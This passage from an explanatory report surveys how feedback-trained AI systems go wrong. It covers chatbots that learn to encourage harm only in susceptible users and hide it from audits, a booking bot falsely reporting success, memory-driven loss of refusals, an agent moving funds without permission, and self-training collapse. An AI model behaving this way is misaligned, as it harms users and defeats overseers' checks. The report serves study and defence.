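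| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The advice setting comes closest to auto-induced shift, because the chatbot changes what the user does and the result affects later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, because their simulated users always enjoyed the harmful action. In the therapy-talk setting, the chatbot mainly learned what certain users already liked to hear.

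Not every real user would reward such replies, so the researchers had most of the therapy users give sensible feedback and a minority approve of harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment the descriptions implied that these users were gullible, but the result held without that cue.

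Encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98% of users, and encouraging no one would lose the approval of the other 2%, so a model scores highest by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the susceptible users. This targeting also makes the behaviour hard to find, because a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no susceptible user.

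Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Models trained on exploitable feedback often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared.

Two remedies had disappointing results. The first was to mix established safety examples into each round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk. They did improve scores on the public tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

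The second remedy used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot then learned to nudge users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about the destination, which the filter was worse at catching. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the overtly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

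Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights. But the researchers had built the exploitable feedback into their simulated users, so the experiments show what training can do with such feedback, not how often real people give it. The conversations were also very short. When the researchers optimised over as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't get significantly worse.

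### Evidence from people who use chatbots

The nearest equivalent with real users comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a model to predict which replies users of the company's chatbot would give a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared the resulting chatbots in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version.

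A small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. Users originally gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so the larger gain means roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The statistical significance calculation treats every prompt as independent, but the company assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. This matters most for the smaller gain.

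People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot began to say goodbye too early, and in some conversations it did so at every turn. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger one, while its helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. This is reward hacking with real users, but much milder than in the simulations. The training data came from earlier conversations rather than repeated rounds with each new model, so the experiment doesn't test whether a feedback loop would have made the behavior more extreme.

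However, real users can rate worrying conversations more highly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had chosen to rate. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user would come away with false beliefs or hand over decisions that depend on personal values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, often with signs of regret.

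This is good evidence that thumbs-up data can reward harmful replies, but weaker evidence about how training on that data would affect a model. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate analysis of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's trained reward models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to artificial prompts, choosing from more replies had little effect on how often the chosen reply was harmful.

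*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that people generally prefer flattery. In three collections of human judgments, people chose the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with a correct factual claim. But preferences varied widely. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on the public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while raters in a project designed to collect diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

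Even without further training, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. An operator can therefore check for targeting by sending the same request with several user profiles, including those of vulnerable people, and comparing the replies.

Other audiences can produce similar pressure. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports sharp increases in deception alongside small gains in performance when language models were trained on feedback from simulated audiences. The tasks included selling products and attracting engagement on social media. Like the results of the Williams experiments, these findings depend on how faithfully software imitates an audience.

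### What engagement ranking promotes

Social-media feeds have been learning from user behaviour for much longer than chatbots, and on a far larger scale. Claims about their influence often combine two findings that need separate evidence, that ranking favours certain content and that it changes people. Researchers can establish the first by comparing feeds, but the second requires measuring people, preferably after assigning them to different feeds at random.

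In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The company measured these by assigning points to users' reactions. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported from internal documents that a like had counted for one point, a reshare for five and a substantial comment for up to 30. Company researchers warned that angry and misleading posts scored well, since arguments also produce long comments.

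The documents also describe a change in what people posted. Staff of one Polish political party told Facebook that the ranking change had led them to go from an even balance of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. This is auto-induced shift through the people who write posts, because the ranking rewarded certain posts and people who wanted attention wrote more of them. The figure is one party's own estimate, so it can illustrate the mechanism but not show how widespread it was.

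Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide a firmer comparison in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In a February 2023 audit, they asked Twitter users about posts from their personalised feed and posts they would have seen in a chronological one. The personalised feed, which was ranked by engagement, showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said the political posts it selected made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

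Those answers describe immediate reactions, so they don't establish a lasting change in attitude. They do show that engagement was a poor proxy for what users wanted from political posts. When the researchers simulated a ranking based on users' stated preferences, angry and hostile posts became less common, but the feed might also have shown people more posts from their own political side.

### Whether feeds change the people who read them

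The largest early experiments found no such change in users. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. The results, published in 2023, showed that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a noticeably different mix of posts. Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right* notes that the switch had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

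However, those users had already spent years with a personalised feed, so removing it could show whether continued exposure mattered, but not whether earlier exposure had a lasting effect.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the effects of switching feeds in both directions. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a personalised or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the personalised one used the platform more and became more conservative on some questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), these included political priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Moving in the opposite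 direction had no comparable effect.

The shifts were small, at about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 55th. The researchers point out that this happened in only seven weeks, but it is unknown whether longer exposure would add to the effect. They found no change in which party people said they supported.

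The personalised feed showed more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and users began to follow some of those activists. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that they kept following these accounts after the personalised feed was switched off. The proposed mechanism is that the old ranking continued to influence what users saw, because the list of followed accounts is also an input to the chronological feed. Switching a system off and finding no change is therefore poor evidence that it never had an effect. Operators must also keep a randomly chosen group of new users, who have not yet encountered the system, away from it.

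Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment that changed the content more precisely. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes how they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing people more or fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes changed how warmly they felt towards the opposing party by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was again small, but the experiment links a particular kind of post to a change in attitude.

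The evidence that engagement ranking promotes some kinds of content is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes people, and the changes measured so far are modest. None of these experiments tested whether a ranking system came to promote political posts because doing so changed users in ways that made them easier to predict or keep. A feed that simply promotes whatever gets replies could have produced the same results. To find out, researchers would need to repeat Krueger and colleagues' simulated comparison on a live platform, using training processes that differ only in whether they can benefit from changing users.

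### Inputs from hostile users

So far the system has influenced people who weren't trying to influence it, but some users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay did try. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and several messaging apps on 23 March 2016, aiming it at Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day it had posted racist and pro-Nazi messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft's statements only partly support the common account that its chatbot Tay learned racism from its users. The company wrote on Tay's web page that it had built the chatbot mainly from anonymised public data, which staff had filtered, along with material by writers who included improvisational comedians. It also promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Two days after the release, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He blamed "a coordinated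 attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

Lee didn't identify the vulnerability or explain whether conversations changed the model's weights, a store of phrases or something else. Reporters found that some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to "repeat after me". Copying a sentence on request requires no learning, so freezing the model would not have prevented those posts. Other offensive posts were not simple repetitions, but the public record doesn't show whether they came from that day's conversations or from the original data.

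Lee also mentioned that Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of users before release. Such tests show how a system responds to typical people, but a hostile group looks for the few inputs that work and shares them. It can also send far more than its share of the data. If 50 accounts each send 200 messages, a system that learns equally from every message gives them as much influence as 10,000 people who send one each. Limiting how much each account can contribute would reduce that advantage, though attackers can open more accounts. Engineers should therefore rehearse such an attack before release by having a small team try to steer the updates and test every feature that repeats users' words in public.

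## Training a system on its own answers and memories

In self-training, a model learns from labels, scores or tasks that it produced itself. It needs no answer key and no user ratings, which hostile users could corrupt. Developers use self-training mainly because correct answers are expensive, and because nobody may have them for the hardest problems. But the model's own labels can only reflect what it already tends to produce, while a click, though a poor sign of success, comes from outside the system.

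### Learning from a majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested a simple version on mathematics problems. One update goes as follows:

1. The software picks a batch of problems, usually 16, without their answers.
2. The model attempts each problem 32 times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. The software reads off the final answers and takes the commonest one as the label. Attempts without a readable answer don't get a vote.
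4. Each attempt that ends in the label earns a reward of 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
5. A learning algorithm makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. The updated model then produces both the answers and the labels for the next batch.

Training a model on its own most common answers can work because correct answers agree with one another, while wrong ones often differ. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A vote among 32 attempts will almost always pick the right answer, even though most of the attempts are wrong. Training on the winning answer then raises the accuracy of individual attempts towards that of the vote.

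Many attempts can give the same wrong answer if a question is easy to misread. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote among 32 attempts then picks that particular wrong answer about 62% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 attempts picks it about 96% of the time. Adding attempts makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which in this case is wrong.

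The table shows what training does next if the 45% answer wins every vote and each update multiplies its odds by 1.5. It also shows the reverse case, in which the 45% answer is right and the 40% answer is wrong.

| Updates | Average reward | Accuracy if the 45% answer is wrong | Accuracy if the 45% answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 55% |
| 2 | 65% | 26% | 65% |
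| 5 | 86% | 10% | 86% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The reward rises the same way in both cases, so nobody can tell from the reward alone whether the model is improving or becoming fixed on a mistake. If the most common answer is right for 70 such questions out of 100, overall accuracy rises from 43.5% to about 69%, so the method is worth using when the most common answer is usually right. The model's answers to the other 30 questions become very hard to correct, because it has almost stopped giving the right ones and training can only reinforce answers it gives.

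This arithmetic treats every question separately. In a real model, all questions share the same weights, so an update on one question changes the answers to others. That can spread a sound method or a bad habit.

### One answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues mostly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model specialised in mathematics. They trained it on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. At its best, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original. On two of the training sets, it matched a model trained with the true answers.

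The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, most from a website for training in competition mathematics. Accuracy again rose at first about as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three-quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. After 1,200 updates the model answered every problem with 1, surrounded by a few meaningless words. Training also collapsed in a longer run on one of the other sets, and when a newer model twice the size was trained on DAPO.

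A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every problem. This is easier to learn than solving the problems, which would earn no more. The reward and a measure of how far the model had moved from its original behaviour both jumped at about the time that accuracy collapsed.

The collapse did not appear when the researchers trained the model on only the 30 problems of a single competition. The model settled on one answer per problem and kept its accuracy, presumably because its answers no longer disagreed and so left it nothing to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a constant supply of new problems pushes a model towards giving the same answer to every problem. If so, adaptive systems are especially vulnerable to this collapse, because they keep receiving new cases.

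*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure outside mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions with majority-vote rewards. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated questions, such as how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and the top speed of a wheel slowed by friction. In both cases the model reached the correct result in its written working (68.4 grams for the sugar) but then gave 0 as its final answer. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.0 because the software compared only the final answers from each attempt, and they all matched.

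In these tests, only models with extra mathematical training made lasting gains from majority voting. A Llama model of similar size got worse at mathematics while its reward went up. Rewarding a model for confidence, measured by how strongly it favoured particular next words, led to collapse in every setting tested.

Wrong labels alone don't explain these failures. In a separate experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to some questions with the model's most common wrong answers. The Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with as many as 70% of the labels wrong, although performance suffered for other combinations of model and subject once half were wrong. These labels were fixed in advance, so answering 0 to everything would have earned very little. Under majority voting, the model's own answers change the labels. This is another case of a system changing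 its own inputs, and it is probably more dangerous than many fixed errors.

### Repairs to self-made rewards

If changing labels cause the trouble, the obvious fix is to keep them constant. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on the answer to every problem, stored the results as labels and trained on those. Training was much more stable than with continually updated labels, and performance was about the same. However, any mistakes in the stored labels remain throughout training.

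Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, let the labels improve slowly. They keep a second copy of the model, the teacher, and use its majority answers as labels. After every update the teacher's weights move a little towards those of the model in training:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

α rose from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. The teacher takes about 70 updates to move halfway toward an unchanging model when α is 0.99, and about 6,900 when it is 0.9999. A sudden error in the current model's behavior therefore has little effect on the labels it is trained to match.

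Their other fix has a second language model rewrite each problem in different words. The model in training answers both versions, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for the other. A mistake that depends on the wording then often earns no reward.

The table shows the percentage of problems that one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K has fairly easy word problems. The other two tests come from American mathematics competitions, and AIME is the hardest of the three.

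| Source of labels | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Majority vote | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Vote on rephrased question | 88.0 | 51.2 | 11.9 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| True answers | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

On the easy test, the model's own labels worked at least as well as true ones. Its score rose from 28% to 92% without any outside answers, which suggests that it could already solve most of these problems and mainly learned to do so reliably. On the hard tests, true answers worked clearly better. Training on majority votes also collapsed here, so the figures for that method presumably describe a version saved before the collapse.

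Rephrasing kept training stable on an easier set of problems but not on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues think the easier problems may allow more varied rewording. Rephrasing also can't catch a model that answers 0 to everything, because it answers 0 to every rephrased question too. The slow teacher kept training stable on both sets, and its labels grew more accurate as training went on. When the researchers froze the teacher, label accuracy hardly changed and the results were worse.

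The slow teacher has worked in training runs that have a planned end and a fixed schedule for α. An adaptive system keeps updating indefinitely, and if its current model drifts in a bad direction for long enough, the teacher will eventually drift the same way.

Filtering out uncertain labels is simpler. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of the DAPO problems on which the original model's attempts agreed most. Training on this easier third didn't collapse even after three passes through the data, and it matched the results of training on the whole set with true answers. The reward settled near 0.9 almost at once, so there may have been too little disagreement left to change the model much. The researchers accept that longer training could still lead to collapse.

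This kind of filter would remove the 45% mistake in the earlier example, but it would keep a mistake that the model makes 90% of the time. It also has to use the original model's votes, because a model that has begun to collapse gives the same answer to a question every time, so all its labels would pass.

Rahman and colleagues found that preparation also matters. A small Llama model that had not benefited from majority voting did benefit after they first trained it on 43,500 mathematics problems with full worked solutions, especially if they had already trained it on a large amount of mathematical text. But they had selected only solutions with correct final answers, so the process still included outside checking, at an earlier stage.

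All these repairs compare the model's output with more output from the same model or a closely related one. They can detect an answer that changes with the wording of the question or has changed over time. They can't distinguish knowledge from a misconception that was there from the start and stays the same when the question is reworded.

Voting is also unusually easy in mathematics, because software can check whether two final answers match. To find the most common of thirty-two replies to a customer, somebody must first decide which differences matter. Developers would probably use another language model for that, and its mistakes might resemble those of the model in training.

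### Correct practice, weaker safeguards

An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, usually with tools such as a browser or a command line. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that keep changing themselves through training, memory, new tools or new ways of organising the work. They call it "misevolution" when these changes cause unintended harm.

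Shao and colleagues examined self-trained models, including some built with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents programming tasks and then practises solving them. Software outside the model checks the solutions by running the programs. Even so, every model the researchers examined became less safe after self-training, as measured by standard tests of how models respond to harmful requests. When they repeated the training on two small models and tested them every ten updates, safety declined gradually over 200 updates.

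The system could stop refusing dangerous requests even if the practice tasks contained nothing harmful. The reward didn't depend on refusing them, so nothing preserved that behaviour while the weights changed for other reasons. An agent trained to operate a computer also refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords before self-training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

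A short round of safety training at the end recovered only part of the loss. In one small model, it raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%. Checking that the agent's code runs correctly therefore can't replace checking that the agent still refuses the requests it should.

### When memory changes behaviour

An agent's stored notes can also weaken its safeguards. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software repairs three times. After each round, the agent summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then included those summaries in its instructions and asked it to write harmful programs.

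| Condition | Refused | Produced working harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With stored strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With stored strategies and a warning | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The warning told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. This helped, but the agent was still far less cautious than it had been with no memory. The main comparison was with an empty memory, so it's unclear how much of the change came from the lessons themselves, since any long passage of practical coding advice might make a model more likely to write code.

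A second experiment gave agents memories that favoured a shortcut. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they received. In one medical case, the record favoured reassurance, and when the next patient had been shot, the agent offered comfort and suggested deep breathing. It did this just from reading its notes, without the repeated policy updates that had taught the support assistant described earlier to reassure.

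Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the memories. The warning reduced the average rate across models from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut look successful, so these figures measure how susceptible the agents were, not how often real work would produce such a history.

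The researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see how an agent might build up a misleading history by itself, and gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly deteriorated. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Ten questions are too few to measure exact rates, but a single remembered success was apparently enough to change the agent's behaviour, whereas in self-training the weights drifted over many updates.

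Agents can also store tools they have written and reuse them. In 25 paired tasks, an agent first had a harmless reason to write a tool and then met a similar task with a security risk. In one pair, the tool unpacked compressed files, and the second task supplied a file that might overwrite others elsewhere on the computer. Eight models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. A tool's success on one task is therefore poor evidence that it is safe on the next. The study didn't include agents that started afresh each time, so it doesn't show that reuse made the agents less safe.

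The way an agent organises its work can weaken its safeguards. Software that searched for a better procedure for programming tasks arrived at one that makes three separate attempts and combines them into one answer. With this procedure, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed attempt, which was often the most dangerous one when the request was harmful.

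### Reward hacking within a single task

An agent can start exploiting its score while working on a single task, without new weights or a permanent memory. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen. The model's context, which is everything it has read and written so far, influences what it writes next. If that context includes the results of its earlier actions, the model can change its behaviour to improve those results, and may cause harm as a side effect.

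One form of the problem occurs when an agent revises its own outputs. In a simulation, an agent assigned to raise engagement on Twitter read its earlier posts, saw how they performed and wrote new versions. Over successive rounds, the posts became more engaging and also more toxic. No one told the agent to write toxic posts, but controversial posts attract attention, and the score measured only attention.

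The second form comes from revising the plan. An agent told to pay a bill gets an error message because the account has too little money. It responds by moving money from another account without permission, and the payment goes through. The feedback here is an error message, which few designers would think of as a reward.

Testing only one post, or one payment from a full account, would reveal neither problem. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend testing over more rounds of feedback and introducing unusual events such as errors. For the support assistant, that would mean showing it which of its replies customers had reopened, letting it revise them several times, and having a person read both the first and final versions.

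Neither freezing the weights nor deleting memories between tasks gives any protection here. Stopping after a few revisions limits how far the process can go, but a boundary can be more precise. For example, the surrounding software could refuse any transfer from an account the user hasn't authorised, whatever the agent plans. A toxicity limit is harder to enforce this way, because an agent that revises its posts until they pass may find wording that the toxicity check misses.

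### When outside checks are indispensable

An operator should first use an audit sample to measure how often the model's most common answer is right on the cases it will handle. The level of agreement among the model's answers can't show this. The operator should check each kind of case separately, because the most common answer may be right 90% of the time overall but wrong on nearly every billing question. If it is usually right on every kind of case, mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, and training will stop after a set number of updates, a check before and after training may be enough.

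A system that keeps training indefinitely needs outside checks for as long as it trains. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, a good result at update 400 was little guide to performance at update 1,200. They found that holding back 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174), with true answers, was enough to identify a good stopping point. With accuracy near 50%, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so it would reveal a collapse but could easily miss a slow decline.

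Software can detect some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. It can count how often the same final answer appears across unrelated questions, or raise an alarm when the reward rises unusually fast. These checks take almost no computation and would probably have caught the models that answered 0 or 1 to everything. They wouldn't catch a model that gives a different, confidently wrong answer to each question.

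Correct labels can still leave important behaviour unchecked, as happened with the agents that practised on verified programming tasks. Any behaviour that must not get worse, such as refusing dangerous requests or protecting private data, needs its own test even when the training reward is sound. Like an audit sample, that test has to stay out of the training data and, for an agent, out of memory too.

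A system's memories need the quickest review. A weekly check may be enough for weights that drift over hundreds of updates, but a single misleading success stored in memory can affect the next customer. If an action is hard to undo, such as a refund, a transfer or medical advice, someone outside the feedback loop has to approve it before it takes effect, however well similar actions have scored in the past.

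## Stating which outcomes are acceptable

Whoever approves refunds has to know which ones to refuse, and a learning system likewise needs limits on every outcome it can affect. If the people responsible set no limit on an outcome, training will worsen that outcome whenever doing so raises the score even slightly. The support assistant stopped solving problems because it was scored only on whether tickets were reopened.

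An acceptable-outcome boundary, or boundary for short, is a stated limit on results that the system may not cross, no matter how much crossing it would improve the system's proxy score.

### What happens to outcomes the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the problem with a person and a robot, which stand for any designer and any automated system. They assume that:

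- the person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum;
- the proxy rewards some attributes and leaves out at least one;
- the robot improves the proxy step by step until it gets as high as the resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. This follows because if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly to increase a rewarded one, so it would not have settled yet.

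Suppose a support department divides 100 hours a week among four tasks: answering quickly, writing politely, finding the causes of problems and protecting customers' data. The true value is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each task, so the first few hours on any task add the most value. The proxy is the same sum for speed and politeness only.

| Hours on each rewarded task | Hours on each unmentioned task | Proxy | True value |
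|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 6.3 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 34 | 16 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the department starts at the top row, optimising the proxy helps until the equal split. After that it does harm, and without a boundary it continues to the bottom row. A floor of 16 hours for each unmentioned task stops the decline at 19.7, within 2% of the best possible value. The exact level isn't critical here, since any floor between 16 and 34 hours does at least as well, and even 4 hours gives 17.6.

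Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimisation eventually left the total below its starting level, whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

### When the loss has no limit

The department's value can't fall more than 5.9 points below its best, because no task can get fewer than zero hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level.

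One condition is that moving far enough from the present in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, which here means that they don't extend to infinity. This holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

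The other condition is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. A shop cannot lose more customers than it has, but its debts can keep growing. Outcomes with no natural minimum therefore need limits most urgently. The theorem describes where optimisation ends up if it continues indefinitely, so it does not indicate how soon the harm would arrive.

### Revising the proxy before it does harm

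One remedy in the model is for the person to inspect the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. But if the robot could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain on the proxy, before the first inspection, the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs to increase the rewarded ones.

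The person then rewards the attributes for which a small increase would currently add the most value for the resources it uses. Close to the starting point, any gain on this proxy is a real gain. The person has to choose a new proxy before the robot moves too far from that point, so the method works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

In the support department, suppose each rewarded task starts with 10 hours and gains one more every day. The true value peaks on day 15, returns to its starting level on day 30 and falls to 14.1 on day 40. The proxy was a good choice on the first day and became a bad one only because the system succeeded. With fortnightly reviews, the department would check the system near its best, but with monthly reviews it would check only after the whole gain had gone.

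The model also assumes that the person can see the state of every attribute at each inspection. A real operator has to arrange this, for instance by auditing a sample of both the unmentioned tasks and the rewarded ones.

### How to write a boundary

A boundary limits the damage between reviews, but one like "customers must be treated well" is too vague for software to enforce or an auditor to check. A usable boundary specifies six things.

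| Item | Question to settle | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Which result matters? | The customer's problem is gone |
| Measure | What evidence would show it, out of the system's reach? | Staff phone a random sample of customers after a month |
| Level | What is the worst result that would be acceptable indefinitely? | 60 solved per 100 tickets |
| Period | Over what length of time must the level hold? | Every four weeks |
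| Group | For whom must it hold separately? | Each type of problem, and customers writing in a second language |
| Authority | Who may change it, and how? | The head of customer service, in writing, with reasons |

A learner tends to settle right at the limit it is given. In the earlier example, a floor of 60 lets the assistant reassure about 21% of customers instead of fixing their problems. Doing so raises its score from 70 to 73, so it will do this as often as the floor allows. The company should therefore choose a level it would accept every month, not one so low that reaching it would be an emergency.

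The measure also has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points with a sample of 400 customers. A company that wants to be confident that the true figure is at least 60 percent must therefore act when the sample shows less than about 65 percent.

An average can hide failure for one group or at one time. If 80% of tickets concern passwords and 20% concern bills, the assistant can reach the 60% floor by solving three-quarters of the password problems and no billing problems. If the floor applies to a whole year, the assistant can still pass with eleven months at 66% and one month at zero.

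Whoever sets or changes the minimum acceptable outcome should gain nothing from a higher proxy score. A team that earns bonuses for tickets that aren't reopened has a reason to lower that minimum whenever it would reduce the bonuses.

### Floors, forbidden actions and limits on change

Floors and ceilings limit results but let the system find its own methods. Their weakness is delay, since a floor on problems solved after a month can't help the customers the assistant misled during that month.

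The surrounding software can check for forbidden actions before they happen. For example, a company might forbid the assistant from closing tickets that mention a safety hazard. But a learner may reach the same harmful result another way, as the simulated booking chatbot did after a filter blocked its false claims of success. Bans therefore work best for specific actions that are hard to undo.

One objection is that people can set a minimum, or floor, only for things they have thought of. If the support department sets a floor of 16 hours for finding causes but forgets about data protection, optimizing the proxy reduces data protection to zero. The total is then 17.0, which is better than 14.1 but well below the 19.7 that two floors would give.

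Limits on change are the best answer to this objection. They require everything the proxy leaves out to stay close to its present level, whether or not anyone has thought about it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy assigns the others the same value as the person does, every gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true value. They concede that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. They cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalise large differences between the world and what it would have been like if the system had never existed.

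As a more modest step, a company can set a range for every quantity it already records, such as refunds, cancellations, phone calls and the length of replies, and require a person's approval before any of them moves outside its range. A sudden doubling of phone calls would then stop the software's updates even if nobody had foreseen that reassured customers might phone.

This protection has costs:

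- It covers only what somebody records.
- It produces false alarms. If the company watches 40 unrelated quantities and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per review is 87%.
- It protects whatever exists now, good or bad. If each unmentioned task has 40 hours, a strict limit keeps the department at 19.0 and rules out the improvement to 20. A similar limit on Amazon's résumé tool would have kept it close to the hiring record that made it unfair.

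The company also has to measure change from a fixed reference policy. If it compares each version only with the previous one and allows a quantity to fall by 1% each time, updates every five hours can reduce that quantity by 76% in a month.

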